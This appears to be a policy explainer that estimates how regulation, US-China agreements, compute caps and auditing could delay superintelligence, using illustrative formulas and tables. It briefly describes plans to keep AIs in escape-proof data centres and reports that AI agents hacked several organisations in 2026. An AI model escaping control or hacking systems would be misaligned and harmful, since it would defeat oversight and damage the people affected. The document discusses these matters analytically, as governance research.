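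In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues say governments might adopt such bans anyway if AI causes enough disruption and they have nothing better ready. They aren't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they propose a conditional rule. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky and at what threshold, and companies that crossed it would have incentives to move resources into safety or into spreading existing AI more widely. Forecasters would have to treat this as a delay that happens only if AI reaches the threshold. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also expects governments to try to control the speed of AI development, and complains that supporters of such control haven't agreed on what it means.

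### Rules on release

A rule that makes companies hold models back for longer testing before release leaves every term in the formula the same, because a company can still use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and train its successor. For this reason, the ChinaTalk newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count such a rule as pacing. OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra had already shown that a product can be late while research continues.

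A release rule would slow research only if it also covered internal use. The nine-month rule does, and it reverses the usual order by letting the public use a new model before the company's own researchers can.

If each new training run needs a government licence and researchers stop work during the reviews, four three-month reviews add a year. The delay is shorter if researchers keep improving the software during each review and use those improvements in the next run. A review that applies only to sales may not add any delay.

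### What governments have done

The Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reported in November 2026 that the American and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. The measures they and others had taken affect different parts of the forecasting model.

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. This threshold does not limit training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model that breaks the rules, but only on the European market, so an American company could withdraw the model from Europe and keep using it for research at home.

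American state laws mainly produce information. California's SB 53 makes frontier developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report regularly on risks from their internal use of AI. New York's RAISE Act puts oversight of frontier AI in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither law caps compute. The White House accord with AI companies is voluntary, so it changes the dates only if a company acts differently because of it. These measures could still matter indirectly, since a government would struggle to cap any part of a company's compute without having seen how the company divides it.

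Export controls have a larger effect, though mostly on China. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the US has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and the best Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones. Stricter controls would delay a Chinese ASI. If an American company was going to build the first ASI, they wouldn't delay it, and might bring it forward slightly if American companies bought the chips that China couldn't. The controls would matter much more if American companies slowed down, because the date of a Chinese ASI would then limit how long they could wait.

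A pause on connecting data centres to the power grid, like the one in Texas, is the only measure here that directly affects American companies' compute. It leaves existing sites running, and companies can build in other states or generate their own power. If it held up a tenth of a leading company's planned chips for a year, that company's compute would run about a month behind schedule, since compute that triples every year grows by a tenth in about a month. A single state's pause probably couldn't move a national forecast by more than a few weeks, but similar rules in many states could add up to the slower compute growth in the first row of the table.

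### Does the American government have the authority?

The AI Futures Project believes that the government could require companies to slow down now, with little preparation. One reader commented that no existing law allows this, and discussed two statutes that give the president emergency economic powers. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs in peacetime, which suggests that the Court would also reject a new use of the Act against AI companies. The Defense Production Act helps the government make factories produce more, and using it to make data centres do less would be just as novel.

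A new law would avoid this problem, but the same reader expected it to take four to six years to go from a first draft to an enforceable rule, including 12 to 24 months of public consultation by the agency. A rule that took effect in 2031 would not delay a Superhuman AI Researcher that arrived in 2027. Another reader answered that Congress passed emergency laws within days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. These are blog comments with no legal authority, but the disagreement matters because forecasts depend more on whether a law takes two months or five years to arrive than on whether it caps research compute at 10% or 15%.

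The November 2026 elections somewhat improved the prospects for an AI law. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, and says an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which 80,000 Hours considers unlikely for a strong law. It sees a better chance for stronger export controls, or for a law that makes companies protect their models from theft before they train more powerful ones. Like a safety requirement, such a security law could delay a company that had not met the standard.

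Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also proposed principles for legislation. According to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wants them to be a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state laws. Under this approach, states could set stricter rules than Congress does.

### Could auditors enforce a cap?

A company could evade almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Lifland therefore argues that nearly every proposal short of switching chips off depends on a reliable account of all the company's compute, including proposals that don't mention compute. To enforce the nine-month rule, for example, auditors have to know that no hidden data centre is running a newer model.

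Larsen and Dean describe how such an account could work. The company logs every job on its chips, including who started it and what it was for. AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group, and an outside auditor checks them. They warn that basic auditing would not withstand a company determined to cheat. In the website version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that stronger measures could keep the error to about 6%.

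If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company with a 15% cap could use 21%. In the illustrative formula, this shortens the delay from about ten months to seven. The same error would more than double the compute available under a 5% cap, so very strict caps need much better auditing than moderate ones.

Some evasion would happen outside the company, which could pay another firm to generate training data with AI or train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid both and rely partly on whistleblowers to report violations. One of its readers saw a more basic problem in relying on companies to grant auditors access voluntarily. The only outside group with an employee's level of access is METR at Anthropic, and Anthropic could withdraw that access if an audit threatened to slow the company down. Another reader pointed to banking, where the law gives examiners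 access that a bank can't refuse. Legislators would have to pass a similar law before AI auditors had the same right.

### Would China take the lead?

The most common objection to slowing down American companies is that a Chinese company would build ASI first. If so, the policy would change who builds ASI and delay it by no more than China's lag behind the United States.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, judging by public releases. It thinks the real gap is about two months longer, because American companies use their best models internally before releasing them. It argues that Chinese companies would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and copy techniques that American companies have already tested, so they would have less to follow if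 American companies slowed down. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up even if the US stopped completely.

Cutting research compute would also reduce the American lead by a smaller proportion than the compute itself. ChinaTalk reports an IFP estimate that leading American companies have about 16 times the AI compute of Chinese ones, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. If every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the lead, American companies that gave up three quarters of their research compute would still have four times as much as their rivals and a lead of six and a half months. They would lose half their lead in exchange for a much longer takeoff. If distillation then let Chinese companies close half the remaining gap, as IFP estimates it does today, the lead would be about three months. ChinaTalk concludes that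 the US would lose a good part of its lead under restrictions, but probably not all of it.

Parrack (*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) gives a smaller ratio, nine to one, and still thinks the US has room to slow down. He argues that as AI takes over more of the work, a country with more chips has in effect more researchers. He considers three ways the argument could fail: China might pool its compute while American companies compete, export controls might break down, or the US might lose its lead by accident. Pooling would make a large difference. If three American companies divided a ninefold advantage equally, each would have three times the compute of a single Chinese project. If each then gave up three quarters of its compute, it would have less than the Chinese project.

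Security could matter as much as speed. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so China might steal the models soon after a fast American takeoff. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing capabilities while improving security could leave the US with a larger lead by the time AI is superhuman. Longer testing before release might also help the US keep its lead. If American companies held their models back for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new outputs to learn from, and ChinaTalk expects the gap to stay the same or widen. Anthropic says its new defences have already cut the data collected by distillers, who train their own models on its models' outputs, by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around the defences.

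The US could also speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. That limits both the risk of slowing down and the possible delay. The AI Futures Project thinks domestic policy could add at most about a year unless China also slowed down.

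## How long could an international agreement delay superintelligence?

An agreement between the United States and China could delay superintelligence by a decade or more, but only if it slowed software research as well as limiting chips. The length of the delay would depend on how quickly better software undermined the limits, how many chips someone could hide, and what happened to the accumulated hardware if the agreement collapsed. No such agreement existed in November 2026, so the evidence consists of proposals and calculations.

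### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments act together and ASI arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* recommends this course, which it calls "Plan A", but doesn't predict it. The ten-year delay is therefore a goal and doesn't show how long a real agreement would last. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* that the last stretch of development should take perhaps a decade rather than a single year.

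Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains the scenario's main steps. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, also wrote some of the scenario's text. In the late 2020s, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side can audit. Companies keep training and selling AI there, but under a shared ceiling on capabilities that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, the governments hold the ceiling at the level of the most gifted humans. AIs at that level work on alignment in data centres designed to prevent their escape. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, and an intelligence explosion follows soon after.

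Most of the delay comes from the ceiling and a pause in software progress. The chip audits let each government check that the other is respecting the ceiling, but they don't delay ASI by themselves. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, Plan A pauses software progress from about 2030, while the world's compute grows 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

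In the illustrative formula, software provides 2.5 of the 3 orders of magnitude that AI gains each year during takeoff. If software progress pauses, all four orders of magnitude between AGI and ASI have to come from hardware, which doesn't grow that much until 2040 in Plan A. A pause in software progress could plausibly account for most of a ten-year delay, though the match with ten years is a coincidence, because the distance of four orders is an assumption.

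### A treaty that stops large training runs

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk of AI causing human extinction, have made a stricter proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt progress towards ASI until people can build it safely, which the researchers think could take decades. The US and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs it.

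The draft limits the number of floating-point operations in a training run:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developers submit their code and data, use only approved methods, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

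Developers could give a model that existed before the agreement at most 10²³ operations of further training. These limits are low compared with the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train another one on that scale.

To enforce the limits, governments would track chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into facilities it has declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few companies make the essential parts. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces about 90% of the most advanced processors,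 and only ASML makes the machines that print them.

Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing. They could measure power use and network traffic, install tamper-proof cameras, and rerun some declared jobs to see whether the results match. They could also require slow connections between chips, because with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If they still couldn't rule out prohibited training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

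The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. It allows work on particular applications, such as drug discovery. A research project is easier to hide than a data centre, so verification would depend mainly on people. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier progress. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in approved training runs, which would suggest that someone had done banned research.

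The treaty would have been easier to enforce in 2025 than in late 2026. Scher and colleagues assumed that existing AI could not do much to advance AI research, so companies could safely keep using it. METR has since estimated that AI caused most of a recent doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic. Inspectors would now have to check how companies use their existing models, as well as whether they train new ones. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledges that harmless uses of AI are hard to distinguish from dangerous ones.

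### Better software weakens a compute limit

A fixed limit on training compute allows more capable AI every year if software keeps improving. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after *n* years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as a run of 3ⁿ × 10²⁴ operations would at the start.

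The next table shows how long it would be before a run at the limit could match larger runs that use today's software. The tenfold rate is Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, and the rate of 1.3 is an invented figure for a research ban that works fairly well.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Time to match 10²⁵ operations | Time to match 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
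| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.3 times | 8.8 years | 17.6 years |

The technical body could lower the limit to compensate. Its director could do so immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the US and China approved it. If software efficiency tripled every year, the limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ operations after five years. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, could complete a run of that size in three days. Inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually consumer computers.

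The draft restricts research as well as chips because human researchers could keep improving software without new chips or help from AI. They would complete the illustrative takeoff in 16 years, or in eight if a shortage of chips for experiments didn't slow them down. Delaying ASI by a decade therefore requires software to improve more slowly than it did before AI began to help, either because research is banned or because researchers lack the chips for experiments.

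A limit may weaken more slowly than past rates of algorithmic progress suggest, because many of the best algorithms mainly help large models. But progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. If researchers made another discovery that large during the agreement, inspectors might have little warning.

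Supporters of a slowdown disagree about whether researchers should be allowed to publish. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms, and the countries in the agreement decide which ones are too dangerous to use. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that somebody would probably discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that ASI could run on modest hardware. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting what researchers say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but was open to stricter rules if there were enough political support. Another commenter pointed out a problem with secrecy: if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, either could run it secretly, and the agreement would depend on both being too worried about misalignment to try.

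### Hidden chips and countries outside the agreement

Any search for existing chips will probably miss some. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to complete a prohibited training run of 10²⁴ operations. The table extends their calculation to larger clusters and gives their view of how easy each would be to find.

| Size of cluster | Time to complete 10²⁴ operations | Chance of discovery |
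|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | Probably high |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 H100s | 4 months | Falling, and low for smaller clusters |
| 16 H100s | 2 years | No monitoring required |

In a year, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could do about 30 times as much training as the limit allows. Companies have already trained models with more computation than that without reaching ASI, so it would not be enough with current methods. But the cluster would become more dangerous as software improved, so hidden chips and evasion of the research ban would each increase the risk from the other.

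Alexander reports that Plan A expects the two governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. Plan A calculates that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion. A rough check gives a similar answer. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If a hidden project has only 1.5% of the compute that an explosion would otherwise use, its research runs at about a nineteenth of the speed, so a one-year explosion would take about 19 years.

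The answer depends heavily on that estimate. The AI Futures Project's earlier figure, which covered experiments alone, was a gain of 2.5 times from ten times the compute. With that gain, the hidden project would take only about five years. It could also save time by copying published algorithms. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* says that the team had differing intuitions about hidden projects and remains very uncertain.

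Countries outside the agreement could end the delay even sooner. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the US and China stopped, the next country would catch up with them in a couple of years. If that country then completed the illustrative takeoff at full speed, ASI would arrive about two years later than without the agreement. Under the draft, members would therefore withhold AI chips and the machines that make them from countries that refuse to join, but could keep using chips themselves under supervision. An outsider with few chips might then take far longer than two years to catch up. If a country still tried to build ASI, members could impose sanctions on it and eventually sabotage or destroy its data centres.

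### What happens when a pause ends

A pause can leave developers with a compute overhang, a stock of hardware that accumulates while they aren't allowed to use it for more capable AI. Suppose that the US and China pause AI progress for two years, starting at AGI, but chip factories keep working and usable hardware grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. At the end of the pause, developers have ten times as much hardware. By using it at once, they cover one of the four orders of magnitude between AGI and ASI, which leaves three:

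*T = 2 + (4 − 2 × 0.5) / (0.5 + 5 × 0.5) = 2 + 3/3 = 3 years*

Without a pause, ASI arrives after 1.33 years (16 months). With the two-year pause, ASI arrives 12 months after the pause ends, so the net delay is 1.67 years, four months less than the pause.

This calculation assumes that developers use the extra hardware only for larger training runs, but they could also use it to run more experiments and more AI researchers. The last two rows of the next table multiply the speed of software research by 2.5 and by 5, the AI Futures Project's two estimates of the gain from ten times the compute.

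| Hardware during the two-year pause | Time from the end of the pause to ASI | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't grow | 16 months | 24 months |
| Grows tenfold and allows larger training runs | 12 months | 20 months |
| Also makes software research 2.5 times as fast | 5 months | 13 months |
| Also makes software research 5 times as fast | 3 months | 11 months |

The last two rows somewhat overstate the effect of the overhang, because developers in an uninterrupted takeoff would also acquire some new chips. The pause still delays ASI in every case, but it leaves people much less time between the end of the pause and ASI, the period when AI is most dangerous.

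If hardware keeps improving during a pause, a longer pause would let developers build ASI sooner after it ends. At 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, hardware growth alone would cover the four orders of magnitude between AGI and ASI in eight years, so developers could build ASI as soon as an eight-year pause ended.

### Does slowing down early make takeoff more dangerous?

Gloor discussed an argument in 2023 that slowing early progress makes later takeoff faster by creating an overhang. While a restriction is in force, chips and ideas accumulate, and more companies acquire enough of both to build dangerous AI. When the restriction ends, they can all advance at once. The slowdown then gives researchers more time with relatively weak AI but less time with systems close to ASI, from which they could learn the most.

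Davidson applies this argument to Plan A, under which chips would keep accumulating. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the world would have 100 times as much compute as in 2030. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion that would originally have taken a year would then take two weeks. By 2040, with 10,000 times as much compute, it would take less than a day. Anyone willing to break the agreement could also use the published algorithms that other companies had agreed not to use.

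These times are too precise for the evidence behind them. They extend one estimate across four orders of magnitude, and an explosion lasting less than a day would leave very little time to train new models. If each tenfold increase in compute gave the smaller gain of 2.5 times, the explosion would take 58 days in 2033 and nine days in 2040. Even nine days would probably be too short for governments to negotiate a new agreement.

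How much the faster explosion matters depends on what would have happened without the agreement. Forethought points out that if an ordinary intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster does little additional harm. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, an agreement that fails after chips have accumulated could cause one.

Plan A proposes making it pointless to break the agreement. The US would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese data centres would be in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other. If either country started an intelligence explosion, the other could destroy that country's data centres.

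Davidson doubts that this kind of enforcement would work. Governments would have to detect a violation and respond within days, and the country that broke the agreement might copy its best models elsewhere before losing its chips. He worries most that the other government would decide not to act. The US and China would have to be willing to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up much of both economies. The fear of retaliation that deters a first nuclear attack might also deter a government from enforcing the agreement.

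A more direct solution is to limit chip production. The MIRI draft would let the US and China cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that factories replaced old chips without adding much to the total. In the two-year example, this cap restores the full 24-month delay and the original 16 months between the end of the pause and ASI. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* says a cap would also be easier to enforce than a limit on algorithms. Even without a cap, companies might buy fewer chips because they couldn't use them for training, but this effect would be small in Plan A, where companies keep buying chips to run AI for customers.

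Davidson prefers to freeze hardware and let capabilities rise slowly through better software, at least at first. He argues that this is easier to reverse, because governments could later allow more chips but would struggle to get anyone to destroy valuable data centres. But he admits that adding compute is probably the safer way to make AI more capable. Developers short of compute have more reason to use efficient models that reason in a form people can't follow, instead of large models whose reasoning people can read. Hidden projects can also steal software improvements more easily than data centres.

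One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought heavy restrictions on compute supply could delay superintelligence (ASI) by 15 to 30 years, even if algorithms kept improving. The AI Futures Model run that stopped compute growth in 2027 delayed ASI by at least about 13 years, close to the low end of that range. A later freeze, when AI could already do most of the research, would cause a much shorter delay.

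### How long would the agreement last?

Alexander considers the agreement's collapse the biggest risk of going too slowly. START and New START, the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades in all, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted little more than two years. An AI agreement would have at least an even chance of lasting ten years if its risk of collapse stayed below about 7% a year. At 10% a year, that chance would fall to 35%, and the agreement would last about six of the ten years on average.

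The American and Chinese governments were talking about AI in late 2026, but not about slowing it down. In May, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September, they agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

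Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not take major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed any "globalist" AI regulation. The two governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

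None of these measures limits training, research or the number of chips, so they don't delay ASI directly, but they could make a later agreement easier. Scher and colleagues would begin with measures to build confidence and transparency. To report AI incidents to each other, governments would first need to know what their own companies are doing. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says both countries would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows.

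Chips are a source of conflict. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, and China threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Under Plan A or the MIRI draft, the two governments would have to oversee the chip supply together. But the chip shortage also gives China a reason to negotiate. Alexander argues that China is losing the race and would benefit from an agreement that enforced a tie.

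An agreement may also take effect too late. Plan A assumes that ASI would otherwise arrive in 2030, but Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Alexander writes that Plan A's technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. If governments signed an agreement in early 2027, the technology would be ready in 2028 or 2029, when AI might already be able to do all of its own research. Governments could start sooner by sending inspectors and switching off chips they couldn't monitor, as the MIRI draft allows, but that would cost AI companies and their customers much more.

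## How can the variables be combined into one forecast, and how reliable would it be?

Compute, alignment and policy affect one another, so adding up the delay from each would give the wrong date for artificial superintelligence (ASI). A combined forecast also has to include the chance that people deliberately slow development. In the example below, a 30% chance of a five-year slowdown moves the median date of ASI from 2029 to 2031. Some forecasters moved their dates by more than two years in the autumn of 2026, so a combined forecast is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting the year ASI will arrive.

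### Why the delays don't add up

The illustrative takeoff uses the formula *T = D / (c + m × s)*, and ASI arrives 16 months after AGI. The table shows the effects of the policies separately and together. The compute freeze sets *c* to zero and halves *s*. The limit on AI research reduces *m*, the factor by which AI speeds up software progress, from 5 to 2. The safety requirement takes five years to meet.

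| Policies in force | Delay to ASI | Sum of the separate delays |
|---|---|---|
| Compute freeze | 22 months | |
| Limit on AI research | 16 months | |
| Five-year safety requirement | 44 months | |
| Freeze and research limit | 80 months | 38 months |
| Freeze and safety requirement | 44 months | 66 months |

The freeze and the research limit together cause about twice the sum of their separate delays. A company that loses only new chips or only AI researchers can still rely on the other to make up for the loss, but a company that loses both cannot.

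The freeze and the safety requirement overlap instead, because the same months count towards both unless the freeze also slows the safety work.

### How the variables affect each other

Capability affects compute through revenue, a link that the AI Futures Model leaves out. The AI Futures Project found that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about a year's progress at the rate before the recent acceleration. If a policy halved progress to 7.5 points a year, revenue would grow only 3.2-fold a year. After two years the company would have a tenth of the revenue it would otherwise have had, and less money for chips. The AI Futures Project points out that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company gives to customers, so the real link is looser than this. It expects revenue growth to slow soon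 and uses a figure of five to seven times a year.

Revenue can also weaken a government cap on the share of compute that a company may use for research. The company can use the rest to serve more customers, earn more, and buy more chips. The same share of this larger total then allows more research.

Incidents make policy more likely. After AI agents hacked several organisations in 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not, according to The Indian Express. METR's report on Anthropic led to demands that at least Congress see the full version, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. By late November, senators were calling for action on AI, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. These events show that pressure can build quickly, though they don't amount to a slowdown.

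Job losses could add to the pressure for a slowdown. One reader of the blog Second Thoughts predicted that mass unemployment would eventually make shutting down AI companies the main concern of voters in both American parties. More capable AI can cause more serious incidents and more unemployment, so fast progress tends to make a slowdown more likely.

Competition works against safety requirements, because a company can delay for safety work only until a rival overtakes it. Compute policy can lengthen or shorten that delay. Export controls that slow Chinese companies give American companies more time for safety work, while a cap on American companies alone gives them less.

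### How likely is a slowdown?

One way to include these links is to estimate the chance that a slowdown begins in each year, and to let that chance rise with capability and incidents. A simple version is:

*p = 2% + 1% × C + 2% × I*

Here *p* is the chance that a slowdown begins in a given year if none has begun already. *C* is the progress since the end of 2026, in units of 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *I* is the number of serious incidents in the previous year. The percentages are invented. The next table assumes one unit of progress and one serious incident each year.

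| Year | Chance that a slowdown begins | Chance that one has begun by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 6% | 11% |
| 2029 | 7% | 17% |
| 2030 | 8% | 24% |
| 2031 | 9% | 30% |

If AI improved twice as fast and caused two serious incidents a year, the chance of a slowdown by the end of 2031 would be 47%. A fuller version would lower *p* when companies or countries are competing closely.

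The formula needs a measure of capability that people trust. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested pacing AI development by the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. The percentages are harder to estimate. Serious incidents in 2026 led companies to pause some work for days or weeks, but no government imposed a lasting slowdown, so there is no record of how often incidents lead to one.

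### A weighted example

Suppose that, if nobody slows development, there is a 20% chance of ASI by the end of 2027, 40% by 2028, 55% by 2029, 65% by 2030 and 73% by 2031. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that adds five years to whatever the date would have been. With the slowdown, ASI cannot arrive before 2032, so the overall chance of ASI by the end of 2031 is:

*0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 0% ≈ 51%*

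The third column of the table gives the result for each year. The fourth column uses the yearly chances from the previous table instead of the fixed 30% chance.

| ASI by the end of | No slowdown | 30% chance of a slowdown before ASI | Yearly chance of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 14% | 19% |
| 2028 | 40% | 28% | 37% |
| 2029 | 55% | 39% | 49% |
| 2030 | 65% | 46% | 57% |
| 2031 | 73% | 51% | 63% |

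A 30% chance of a slowdown moves the median forecast for ASI from 2029 to 2031. It lowers the chance of ASI in 2027 only from 20% to 14%, which gives little reason to prepare less for an early ASI. A 10% chance of a slowdown would move the median only to the start of 2030, and a 40% chance would move it to 2032.

The length of the slowdown affects the median only up to a point. A one-year slowdown would leave the median in 2029. A ten-year slowdown would move it to 2031, the same as a five-year one, because ASI would already have arrived by then in just over half of all cases. But going from five years to ten would double the average delay, from 1.5 to three years, so a forecaster should publish the whole distribution as well as the median.

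The fixed 30% also assumes that the slowdown always begins in time. The yearly chances don't add up to 30% until 2031, and ASI may have arrived before then. An ASI that would otherwise arrive in 2028 is delayed only if people begin slowing down by then, and the chance of that is only 11%. With the yearly chances, the median moves by only a few months, to the start of 2030. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both whether and when people will act.

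### Why forecasters should publish two dates

An overall forecast mixes a judgement about technology with one about politics. Suppose one forecaster expects ASI in 2029 without a slowdown and gives a five-year slowdown a 30% chance, while another expects ASI in 2031 and thinks a slowdown is impossible. Both would publish an overall median of 2031. A government that wanted to know how long it had if it did nothing could not tell from these medians that one forecaster's answer was 2029 and the other's was 2031.

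The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts that assume no slowdown because it considers them more informative than guesses about how likely various levels of slowdown are. But someone deciding how much to save for retirement needs an overall forecast that includes the chance that governments act to slow AI development.

Publishing both a no-slowdown forecast and an overall forecast also makes it easier to judge the forecaster later. If governments slow development in 2028 and ASI arrives in 2034, a no-slowdown forecast of 2029 could still have been right. Without the overall forecast, the forecaster could blame any late arrival on the slowdown.

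A forecast can change the policy it tries to predict. US vice president JD Vance appeared to refer to AI 2027 in a May 2025 interview, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which cites The Guardian. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. In November, Lifland warned that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

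If such warnings raised the chance of a slowdown from 30% to 50%, the overall chance of ASI by the end of 2028 in the example would fall from 28% to 20%. The original overall forecast would be too high because people had believed it. A forecaster who allowed for this response would publish a lower number, which might persuade fewer people to act. A no-slowdown forecast mostly avoids this problem because it describes what would happen without the response.

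Forecasting early dates can also speed up development of ASI, by attracting investment or by making governments fear that a rival will build it first. Vance was talking about an AI arms race with China when he seemed to refer to AI 2027. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a more alarming forecast will delay ASI.

### How the AI Futures dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later since it published AI 2027. The table includes two similar milestones for automated coding and a more demanding one, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The coding milestones are the superhuman coder, which the project used in 2025, and the somewhat weaker Automated Coder (AC).

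| Forecast | Median dates | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder: 2030 (Lifland) | |
| December 2025 | AC: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), 2032 (Lifland) | A new model in which AI helps less with research before it automates coding |
| April 2026 | AC: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Faster progress in coding |
| November 2026 | SAR: 2027 (both) | METR's report on Anthropic |

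The AI 2027 scenario was always faster than its authors' median forecasts. In *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of them says the scenario was close to the date most of them considered most likely, around 2027 or 2028. Another participant in that discussion pointed out that a scenario built by repeatedly choosing the most likely next event can be too short. If each of five steps most likely takes three months but averages five because it sometimes takes much longer, the scenario would last 15 months, while the steps would take 25 months on average.

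The December 2025 revision came mainly from changes to the model. With median settings, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one predicted it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the five years roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it automates coding | 2 years later |
| New parameter estimates | 1 year later |
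| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year later |
| Experiment compute included as an input | 1 year later |

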